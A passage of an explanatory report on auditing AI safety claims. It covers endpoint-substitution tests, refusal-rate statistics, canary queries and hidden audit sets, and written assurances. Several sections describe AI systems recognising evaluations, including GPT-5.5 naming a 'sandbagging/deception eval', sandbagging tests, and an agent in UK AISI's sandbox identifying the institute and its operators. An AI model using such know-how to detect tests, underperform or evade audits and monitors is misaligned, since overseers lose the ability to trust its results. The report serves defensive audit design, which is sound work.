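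Audit results can also depend on which product is tested. OpenAI's thresholds for acting against accounts vary between products, so a result from the API may not hold in ChatGPT. Results can differ between settings of the same model as well. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power for each answer. It scored 81.67% on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, just above the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the baseline.

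Finally, the company may change the public system after the audit ends. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. It recorded the change in a public log, but customers who didn't read the log would have had no warning.

### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

An auditor who can't inspect the tested system or the public one can send the same prompts to both and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This is a two-sample test, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a widely used version for language models.

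Their test takes several answers to each prompt from each endpoint. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Let *A*₁ be the average agreement between two answers from the first endpoint, *A*₂ the same for the second, and *A*₁₂ the average agreement between one answer from each. The distance between the endpoints is:

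*D* = *A*₁ + *A*₂ − 2*A*₁₂

If the same system wrote all the answers, answers from different endpoints agree as much as answers from the same endpoint, and *D* is close to zero. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly splits all the answers into two random groups and recalculates *D* each time. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of these values, it counts as a difference, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

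Gao and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, or 250 queries per endpoint. Its median detection rate was 77.4% for models that they had compressed or watermarked. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between closely related Llama models. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at under $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

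An honest provider can serve the claimed model and still produce different text, because providers choose their own temperature (the amount of randomness in the answers), add system prompts, and penalise repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for a temperature that fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. Counting individual answers helps when a provider sends only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model, because a few odd answers stand out even if the average barely changes.

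With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers had set the thresholds to tolerate the same honest variation. With the provider's default settings, however, API-TAIL never detected a 10% substitution by an earlier release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When the researchers fixed the settings and kept the answers short, it detected the same substitution 42% of the time with 200 requests and 71% with 400. An audit endpoint serving an old checkpoint would be a similar case.

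API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.5. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) has the same limit because it ranks each answer from the endpoint among answers from a local copy of the model. The test's developers hadn't tried it against a provider that knows the method and reroutes the revealing prompts.

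Some newer methods test for any change and need far fewer queries per check. Log-probability tracking, a 2025 method, sends the single letter "x" and reads the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over ten requests to each endpoint. It can often detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

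The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the model's output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely next token. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the answer switches between them across requests. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time. The auditor finds five such prompts, samples each 50 times as a reference, and later sends each one three more times.

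A single tied prompt is weak evidence of a change. If nothing has changed and the two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same token 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

The table gives the AUC for both change detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

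| Test | What the auditor needs | Queries per comparison | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from both endpoints | About 250 to each | Median detection rate of 77%, with 5% false alarms |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | 200 | At least 69% detection of a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms up to 6.9% |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 to each | AUC of 0.915 |
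| B3IT | Answers only, after a set-up stage | 15 | AUC of 0.90 |

Setting up B3IT could use more than the hypothetical auditor's entire query budget, since finding the tied prompts took up to 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints. These requests are harmless and cost less than a cent in total, so the auditor should ask for a separate allowance for them in the contract.

These detectors can miss important changes in an audit of safeguards, because nearly all of their signal comes from the model and its system prompt. If a company loosened the threshold of its output monitor, the answer to "x" would stay the same, because no monitor would have blocked it anyway. Chauvin's team tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not change those models, but not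 that it left the filters around them unchanged.

### The result for Claim C

Claim C covers the whole configuration, so the hypothetical auditor has to compare the filters as well as the model. It has 400 queries for this and sends the same 200 requests once to each endpoint. It counts a request as refused if either the model or a filter stopped it.

A request that both endpoints always refuse can't reveal a small difference in their refusal thresholds. The auditor therefore writes requests close to the boundary of the policy, such as questions about testing one's own server, and aims for a refusal rate of about 50%. The auditor sends each request only once because 200 different requests cover more of the boundary than 20 requests repeated ten times. The auditor then can't use Gao and colleagues' test on the answers, because that test requires several answers to the same prompt.

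With 200 queries for each of two refusal rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the difference has to reach nearly 10 points to be significant at the 5% level. The next table gives the chance that the auditor would notice a real difference.

| Refusal rates at the two endpoints | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 17% |
| 50% and 60% | 52% |
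| 50% and 65% | 86% |
| 50% and 70% | 98% |

To detect the difference between 50% and 55% at least 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,565 queries to each endpoint, which is three times its whole budget.

A routing fault is even harder to detect, because it affects only some requests. Suppose 16% of public requests go to servers where the refusal rate is 35% instead of 50%. The overall refusal rate falls by only 2.4 points, and the auditor would detect the fault about 8% of the time, compared with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing were wrong.

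In the invented audit, the audit endpoint refuses 104 of the 200 requests (52%) and the public endpoint refuses 110 (55%). The 3-point difference is well within what chance could produce. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 points fewer refusals at the public endpoint to 13 points more.

Because both endpoints received the same requests, the auditor can narrow this interval by looking at the requests on which they disagreed. The public endpoint refused 26 requests that the audit endpoint answered, and the audit endpoint refused 20 that the public endpoint answered. If the configurations are identical, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and a split of 26 to 20 is not unusual. The narrower interval runs from about 4 points fewer refusals on the public endpoint to 10 points more.

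The auditor can report that it found no difference and would probably have noticed a shift of 15 points, but it shouldn't report that the configurations are the same. Claim A is that under 1% of prohibited requests get through, so a difference of one percentage point could make it false for the system the public uses. The test for Claim C can't rule out a difference that small, so the auditor's conclusion about Claim A still depends partly on trusting the company.

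### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness could make the audit misleading even if both endpoints run the same configuration. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being in an alignment test, at a moderate level or higher, in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving it an incentive to score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, and was the first OpenAI model Apollo Research had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any task in this group. This was one of Apollo Research's more reassuring results, but signs that the model recognised the test complicated it. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model showed moderate or higher awareness of an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without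 it. Some of its reasoning called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have scored well because it recognised the test.

These figures come from tests of deception. They don't show how often GPT-5.5 recognises a test of its safeguards, or whether it then refuses more often. They also count only awareness that the model wrote down, and Anthropic found much more awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity than in its words.

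Still, a modest effect could change the conclusion about Claim A. Suppose the invented company's model recognised 22.1% of the auditor's requests as tests and refused all of those for that reason. Only about 233 of the 299 clean answers would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.997% to about 1.28%, which would no longer support "under 1%".

Comparing the two endpoints can't reveal whether the model recognises the auditor's requests, because it would recognise them at both endpoints and refuse equally often. The auditor has to make the requests harder to recognise by varying their length and style, placing them within longer conversations, and removing repeated phrases that no real user would type.

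The test environment can also reveal that a system is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

OpenAI avoids part of the problem by starting from real use. For one evaluation, it took records of its own staff's work with coding agents, had GPT-5.5 continue them from partway through, and simulated the responses of outside tools. When another model was asked to tell the original records from the simulated ones, it picked the original 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The invented auditor could ask the company to run a similar check on its requests, by mixing them with anonymised user requests of the same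 kind and testing whether a model can pick them out. The check would need to protect users' privacy. The auditor should also use only requests it has already sent, because it would have to reveal them to the company.

### Identifying the configuration and noticing changes

The company could solve much of the problem by giving every safety configuration its own version identifier. The identifier has to change whenever any part of the configuration changes, including the filter policy and the routing rules. If both endpoints return it with every answer, the auditor can spot an honest mistake, such as a forgotten update, without using any of its 400 queries.

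A short acceptance test before each round would also help. The company would list a few requests that the correct version should block and a few that it should allow, and the auditor would send them. This might have revealed UK AISI's problem with GPT-5.5 in time to fix it, depending on what the configuration issue was.

An identifier is only a statement by the company, and a provider willing to falsify its answers can also falsify an identifier unless hardware attestation backs it up. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests existing detection methods against providers that substitute models at random or recognise benchmark questions, and discusses secure hardware as a way to prove which model is running.

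The company should also keep sending the auditor change notices after the test ends. Without them, an auditor can tell that something has changed but not what. After Chauvin's team suspected changes in 2025, it wrote to some of the providers. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. In later work with B3IT, the team found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days, but could confirm only one of them, using Together AI's public log.

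The most direct check on the public system is to keep sampling it through ordinary accounts. The auditor should open the accounts itself, without telling the company which ones they are, and spread the queries over different days, times and subscription tiers, since routing may depend on any of these. The contract has to permit this, because otherwise the auditor would be breaking the company's usage policy, and a ban would end the sampling early. A daily B3IT check of the model would cost almost nothing. To check the filters, the auditor needs a small, regular supply of borderline and prohibited requests.

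### When to repeat the audit

An audit of one configuration loses value each time the company changes it, but a full audit after every change would be impractical. The 37 suspected changes in 2025 came from the equivalent of 42.8 years of observation of a single endpoint, or nearly one per endpoint per year, and Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Some of those changes may have been new hardware or software with no effect on safety. The contract can instead match the size of the retest to the change, as in this version for the invented audit:

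| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| A new model checkpoint | Repeat all three claims |
| A change to a filter, its threshold or its policy | Repeat Claim B, and send 300 new requests for Claim A |
| A change to the routing or the system prompt | Repeat Claim C for the affected users, and Claim A if the endpoints differ |
| Launch in a new product | Send 300 new requests for Claim A through that product |
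| A jailbreak that works from an ordinary account | Replay it, and test the repaired system with fresh requests |
| An unexplained alarm from regular sampling | Require an explanation within five working days, then repeat Claim C |
| Twelve months without any of these | Repeat all three claims |

The company should have some freedom to act quickly. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the company can repair the filter at once, without waiting for the auditor to be available, and notify the auditor the same day. Until the retest is complete, the old result applies only to the old configuration. OpenAI was right to strengthen GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them. Under terms like these, it would also have had to give UK AISI a correctly configured version and enough time to attack it again.

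## When the company can tailor its answers to the auditor

A company under audit usually knows which queries come from the auditor, because they come from a known account or through a separate audit endpoint. A company that wants to pass may use this knowledge to answer the auditor more carefully than it answers the public, or it may show the auditor a compliant system and change it after the audit. The hypothetical auditor would probably detect a shift of 15 percentage points in refusals by comparing the audit and public endpoints, but a company may need to alter only a handful of answers, which the comparison could miss.

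Most of the theory about companies that can tailor their answers comes from research on fairness in classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The usual measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference in how often two groups get a yes. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

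Meta runs a public Ad Library that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators used these searches as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scam ads. A Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, examined how the company prepared for that test (republished in Carrier Management, 2025).

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when looking for fraudulent ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last week of the effort, staff found fewer than 100 of these ads, and none in the last four days. Japan did not adopt the advertiser verification that Meta had feared. Meta added the method to a playbook for other markets and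 built country-by-country keyword lists to mimic what regulators might search for.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair defence of each deletion, but the regulators' searches were good evidence about scam ads in general only while Meta treated the ads they found like any others. After the clean-up, the results mainly showed how thoroughly Meta had removed scam ads matching those keywords.

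A company that blocked the auditor's 300 requests for all users would distort an audit of safeguards in the same way. Sending those requests to both endpoints wouldn't reveal the distortion, because both would block them.

### Choosing queries that leave little room for change

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposed a standard called manipulation-proof auditing for companies that change their model after the audit. Let *H* be the set of models the company might use, *h* the model it shows the auditor, and *S* the set of audited queries. The company can later switch to any model in *H* that gives the same answers as *h* on *S*, because the auditor could catch a changed answer by repeating the query. An estimate of the fairness gap is manipulation-proof to within ε if it is within ε of the gap of every such model.

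Suppose a lender ranks 1,000 applicants by income and approves everyone above a secret cut-off. The auditor knows this rule but not the cut-off. It asks about the applicant in the middle, and the answer rules out about half of the possible cut-offs. It then does the same with the applicants still in doubt. After ten questions, the auditor knows all 1,000 decisions, and the lender can't move the cut-off past any applicant without contradicting an earlier answer.

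Yan and Zhang's general method is similar. At each step, it chooses the query that leaves the fewest further queries to make in the worst case. It stops when the gaps of all the remaining models lie within 2ε of each other, and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. Finding the best query is computationally intractable in general, so Yan and Zhang also designed a more practical randomised method.

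Random sampling doesn't prevent the company from changing its decisions after the audit. In one example, the auditor queries a random half of a group, and the company can set each person's decision independently. The estimate is accurate on the day of the audit, but the company can later shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points by changing its decisions about the other half.

The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows *H* and that the company doesn't change its answers to the audited queries, so it doesn't cover a company that gives the auditor one answer and the public another. Researchers have also tried the method mainly on simple models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) ran it on linear models for comparison, but left out one dataset because the original code handles only two groups.

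### What a flexible model can still hide

The lender with a single cut-off is easy to audit because each answer reveals many others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined the opposite case, in which the company's models can fit any pattern of answers. They proved that the distance between the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the audit is then

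2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀)

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor queried. The maximum is 2, because the gap can run from −100 to +100 points. An auditor who queries 10% of each group reduces the distance only to 1.8, and it makes no difference which 10% the auditor chooses. No strategy, however clever, can therefore beat random sampling.

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs, truthful answers during the audit, and no later change to those answers. It also applies when the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, because the auditor can't rule out any pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any answers on a limited set of cases while remaining accurate elsewhere, as many modern models can.

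In the experiments, the auditor queried 10% of each of three datasets. The company had very little room for change with linear models on the two larger datasets, but almost the maximum possible with flexible tree-based models on two of the three. A large language model is far more flexible than any of these models. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, since it can put a list of requests with fixed answers in front of it.

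Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can always add after a finite audit. To widen the gap, the company would approve rejected members of the favoured group and reject approved members of the other group. Let *N* be the number of these people, *B* the number of people the auditor can query, and *s* the size of the larger group. The company can then widen the gap by at least

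(*N* − *B*) / *s*

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants in two groups of 5,000, and the lender approves half of each group, so the gap is zero and *N* is 5,000. After an audit of 1,000 applicants, the company can create a gap of (5,000 − 1,000)/5,000, or 80 points. This calculation assumes that the auditor spends every query on a decision the company would want to change. In a random sample, only about half of the queries would do so, and the company could create a gap of about 90 points.

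The auditor can't target only those decisions, because a sample of rejected members of one group and approved members of the other would make even a fair lender look extremely unfair. Verma and colleagues give a second formula for an audit set with equal numbers from both groups that reproduces the true gap within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender in the example could create a gap of at least 89.5 points. The auditor therefore gives up some protection against later changes to get an accurate estimate at the time of the audit.

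These bounds assume that the company keeps its audited answers, can fit any pattern, and wants the widest possible gap. In experiments with real linear models and neural networks, the shifts were smaller than the bounds. Larger audits reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them.

If the auditor's pool in the invented audit contains 10,000 prohibited requests, the equivalent bound is 97%, because the company could keep blocking only the 300 it has seen and let the rest through afterwards. A company is unlikely to go that far, since it would have to answer almost every request for malware. It is more likely to loosen its blocking slightly to please customers, and only new queries after the audit can reveal that.

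### Altering two answers out of 400

A company can also leave its system unchanged and falsify some of its answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers it has to alter. Suppose the auditor queries 400 people, 200 from each group, and the gap is one point above the limit. Changing one person's answer moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the company can pass by altering two answers. In general, it has to alter at least

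*m* = (*d* − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up, where *d* is the true gap in the audit set, ε is the largest gap allowed, and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group. An unbalanced sample makes cheating easier. If the smaller group had only 40 people, one altered answer would be enough.

To catch the company, the auditor can plant canary queries, whose true answers it already knows from an independent source, such as the public version of the system. Suppose the company alters *m* of *n* answers, the auditor plants *k* canaries, and each canary has a probability *q* of going unrecognised. The chance that the company alters at least one canary is then

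1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

The table gives this chance for 20 canaries among 400 queries.

| Altered answers | Company never recognises a canary (*q* = 1) | Company recognises one in five (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| 40 | 87.8% | 81.1% |

Canaries work well only against large deceptions. To have a 95% chance of catching a company that altered two answers, the auditor would have to make 311 of its 400 queries canaries, so it would already know most of the answers. Small deceptions matter less, though, because sampling error in an audit of this size is about 5 points. To hide an excess of 20 points, the company would have to alter 40 answers.

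### Hiding the real audit inside a larger one

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that prevents the company from knowing which answers the auditor will read. With a candidate set of 2,000 people and an audit of 400, it works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the 2,000 candidates.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits the company to those answers without revealing them.
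3. The auditor secretly selects 400 candidates at random and includes its canaries among them.
4. The auditor fetches those 400 answers by private information retrieval, and checks a proof that they come from the committed set.
5. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the answers to the canaries with the ones it already knows.

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. To fetch the second of three answers, the auditor writes the list 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the company can multiply each one by the matching answer and add up the results without decrypting anything. If the answers are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is the second answer. Only the auditor can decrypt this sum. The company has used all three answers in the same way, so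 it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

A dishonest company therefore has to spread its alterations over all 2,000 candidates. According to the paper's main theorem, it passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it alters

*m* = (*d* − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, where *d* is now the gap in the candidate set and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of its smaller group. The square root is a safety margin for the company, because the auditor may happen to draw an unfavourable sample. With equal groups, an excess of one point and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 0.209, and the company would alter (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. This is 11% of the candidate set, compared with 0.5% of the audit set in the ordinary audit. The chance that 20 unrecognised canaries catch the company rises from 9.5% to about 90%.

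This comparison is too favourable to the protocol, because the theorem gives a larger number of alterations than the company needs. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation suggests that about 84 alterations would give the company a 95% chance of passing, and 20 canaries would catch it about 58% of the time. A company that accepts a 50% chance of passing could alter just 10 of the 2,000 answers, with the same 9.5% risk of being caught as in the ordinary audit.

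The experiments used data on credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and hate speech (HateDay), with seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Godinot and colleagues assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap, and calculated the chance of detection from their formulas. With 50 canaries and *q* = 0.8, three of the results were:

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
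|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit-card defaults, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The HateDay figures are low because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates and the gap is under one point. The other rows of small numbers show a near-doubling because the calculation has the company remove its whole gap, rather than the half it wanted to hide, which doubles the share of altered answers. It does this because, in all seven combinations, the safety margin in the theorem was larger than the gap allowed, so no number of alterations could meet the theorem's condition. A company that accepted a lower chance of passing could alter fewer answers.

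The cryptography takes little computation. After the setup, one retrieval takes about 1 millisecond from a database of 128 KiB and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 GiB, and 2,000 yes-or-no answers would fill only 250 bytes. Answering five times as many queries is a larger burden on the company. The company also still knows all the candidates, so it can prepare for the whole set, much as Meta prepared for a whole list of keywords. Godinot and colleagues present the protocol as a proof of concept. A stronger version would run the model on encrypted queries that the company can't read, but that takes far more computation.

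### From fairness gaps to refusals

A company that wants to falsify a refusal rate has to alter particular answers. Suppose the invented company's public system complies with 2% of prohibited requests, so Claim A is false and about 6 of the auditor's 299 requests would normally succeed. The auditor needs 299 refusals to support Claim A, so the company has to alter all six answers. It has no reason to alter the other 293, because the system already refuses those requests.

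This changes which canaries are useful. The formula for fairness audits assumes that the company is equally likely to alter any answer. In a refusal test, the auditor learns nothing from a canary that the public system blocks, since an honest company and a dishonest one would both block it. If the auditor picked 20 of its 299 requests at random and checked them on the public system, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the six.

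The auditor should instead use canaries, which are prompts it has already seen get through the public system. A company that blocks every failure it sees on the audit endpoint will block these as well, unless it recognises them. If each canary goes unrecognised with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of catching the company with *k* canaries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With three canaries, this is 99.2% if *q* = 0.8 and 87.5% if *q* = 0.5.

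The hypothetical auditor can look for such prompts by starting with the test of Claim B, where the topical classifier missed six answers about large-scale scanning. It can use an ordinary account to try variations of the requests that produced those answers. It should exclude the resulting canaries from its estimate for Claim A, because it chose them knowing that they produce failures.

The auditor also has to allow for randomness in a language model's outputs. If a canary gets through the public system 60% of the time, an audit endpoint running the same system will still block it 40% of the time, so one blocked canary is weak evidence of cheating. The same endpoint would block all five of five such canaries only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). To learn each canary's success rate, the auditor needs to try it several times in public, which uses up part of the query budget.

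The company can try to spot canaries by searching its logs for earlier copies of the auditor's requests. If it finds one, it can let the request through on both endpoints. The auditor can make canaries harder to spot by spreading the public tries over several accounts and sending a reworded version to the audit endpoint, after checking that the new wording fails about as often as the original.

None of this catches a company that blocks the auditor's known requests for everyone, as Meta did with its ads. To catch that, the auditor needs to send new requests of the same kind from ordinary accounts after the main test. If none of the 299 audited requests gets through but 6 of 100 new ones do, the company has probably fixed only what the auditor could see.

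A company that wants to alter its answers also has to find the failures, which its own filters missed. It could set a stricter filter threshold for the audit account, but this would also block more harmless requests, and the auditor might notice when comparing the two endpoints. Staff could instead read every answer before releasing it. They would be more precise than a filter but slower, so the auditor should also compare the endpoints' response times.

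The hidden audit set helps less here than it does with fairness. Suppose the company has to answer 1,500 candidate requests, of which 30 would get through, and the auditor secretly reads 300 of the answers. If the company leaves one failure in place, the auditor has a 20% chance of finding it, so the company has to alter all 30 to have a 95% chance of a clean result. Without the hidden set it would have to alter only six, but 30 is still just 2% of the answers, and the protocol doesn't improve canaries that fail in public. The auditor would also reveal 1,500 test requests instead of 300, and the company might have to produce five times as much hazardous text. A few good canaries are probably a better use of the budget.

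### Keeping prior knowledge private

Canaries work because the auditor knows something about the right answers and the company is unaware that the auditor knows it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this advantage more generally. It describes the auditor's prior knowledge as a set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect from an honest company. If the company knows this set, and the set contains at least one fair model, the company can choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor whose prior knowledge comes from a public dataset therefore has no protection against such answers.

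They then gave the auditor a private dataset with correct labels. The auditor counts how often the company's answers disagree with the labels, and suspects manipulation when the count passes a threshold. The analysis assumes the worst case for the auditor: the company recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering any. It also assumes that an honest company never crosses the threshold, which rules out false accusations.

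The experiments used US employment data and photographs of celebrities. They simulated cheating by applying four standard methods for repairing unfair models to the audit set alone. A company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples removed the room for cheating only when the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor could set a tight threshold. On harder tasks, the company could hide its alterations among the errors that an unaltered model would make.

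An auditor of safeguards can apply this by including requests that the written policy plainly allows. A company that has tightened its filters for the audit account may refuse some of them, and those refusals would be hard to explain as honest errors. Borderline requests are better for comparing two endpoints, but they work less well here because experts may disagree about the right answer.

### How often to check, and how much to penalise

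Even a good chance of detection won't deter a company that loses little when the auditor catches it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, modelled an agency that pays people according to what they report and can audit only some of them. If a false report brings a payment, the auditor checks it with probability *p*, and the agency imposes a penalty on anyone it catches, the expected gain is

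payment − *p* × penalty

In one of their examples, a person receives 1 for an honest low claim and 2 for a high claim, but loses 4 if caught making a false high claim. If the probability of being caught is *p*, lying brings 2 − 4*p* on average, which is more than 1 only if *p* is below 1/4.

Now suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of whom are entitled to the high payment, and the agency can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people make high claims, the agency can audit 40% of them, and lying doesn't pay. If everyone makes a high claim, the agency can audit only 20%, and lying pays. Either situation can sustain itself. Das and colleagues judge an audit policy by the worst outcome that can sustain itself, and by that standard the agency needs more than 250 audits to deter lying. A higher penalty would reduce this number, because doubling the penalty lets the agency halve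 the audit probability without changing the incentive to lie.

The model describes many small claimants, none of whom can affect the audit rate alone, and its audits always expose a lie. An AI company negotiates with its auditor directly, and canaries can miss. The basic comparison still applies if it includes the chance of detection. Tailoring the answers doesn't pay if

*a* × *P* × *L* > *g*

where *a* is the chance that the auditor runs a canary check, *P* is the chance that the check catches the company, *L* is what the company then loses, and *g* is what it gains from passing dishonestly.

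Suppose the invented company would gain $5 million by cheating, and the auditor runs a canary check in half of its audits. If the check catches cheating 90% of the time, the company's loss from being caught has to exceed about $11 million to deter it. If the check catches cheating only 9.5% of the time, the loss has to exceed about $105 million. Since a few canaries add little burden, the auditor should include them in every audit, which would halve both figures.

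Very large penalties would also worry honest companies, which may well refuse the audit if they can. If random variation makes an honest company look guilty in 1% of checks, a $105 million penalty costs it about $1 million per check on average. The contract could instead require a second round with fresh canaries before any penalty applies. If each round has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would wrongly accuse an honest company about once in 10,000 audits.

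## Verifying claims without seeing the confidential evidence

An auditor may need evidence that the company refuses to show. In the invented audit, the auditor tested Claim C by comparing answers from the audit and public endpoints, but could not rule out a difference of several percentage points. Reading the configuration files on both sets of servers would give a firmer answer. The company refuses to share these files because an attacker could use the filter thresholds and routing rules in them.

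The table lists five substitutes for direct inspection, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Substitute | What the company puts in | What the auditor gets | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | Its own knowledge | A signed statement | The company | A few hours of staff time |
| Redacted document | The document | The parts left visible | The company's choice of what to hide | Legal review |
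| Trusted intermediary | The full evidence | Answers to agreed questions | The intermediary | Fees, and one more party that could leak |
| Computation in secure hardware | Secret code or data | A result with a signed report from the processor | The chip maker, the machine's host and the program | Special hardware, and work to build and check the program |
| Cryptographic proof | Secret data and a fingerprint of it | A result with a proof that the auditor can check | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Heavy computation, which grows with the task |

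The order is not strict, because a competent intermediary who reads everything may learn more than an auditor who receives a perfect proof of a narrow statement.

### Written assurances

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. That review would be of little use if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, so METR also asked OpenAI to answer a list of questions, which METR called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

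METR published more detail in its next evaluation, which covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by listing its own assumptions next to summaries of OpenAI's statements. The last column of the table below lists records that could be used to test each statement.

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI stated | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training settings and the code that computes rewards |
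| The model's ability to underperform or tamper unnoticed had not jumped | Its capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute | Compute records and results for earlier models |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Internal test results |
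| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions, and gave it no security-critical access without some human oversight | Access permissions and logs |

METR disclosed that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. Even if they are true, their wording could leave problems undisclosed. "No direct training pressure" doesn't exclude indirect pressure, "some human oversight" could mean very little, and a company can truthfully say it knows of no contrary evidence if it never looked for any. An auditor should follow up on each of these qualifiers.

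Written assurances are still worth having, because they take little effort to obtain and a false one can damage the company that signed it. But they must be specific enough for evidence to refute. A statement that the invented company's two endpoints are "equivalent" commits it to almost nothing, whereas a single log entry could disprove a statement that every server behind both endpoints loaded configuration file 41 from 1 to 14 March. The auditor should also ask who checked the statement and how, and get the company to promise to correct it if it learns of a mistake. If the company will sign only the vague version, it may not be confident that the specific one is true.

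### Redacted documents and trusted intermediaries

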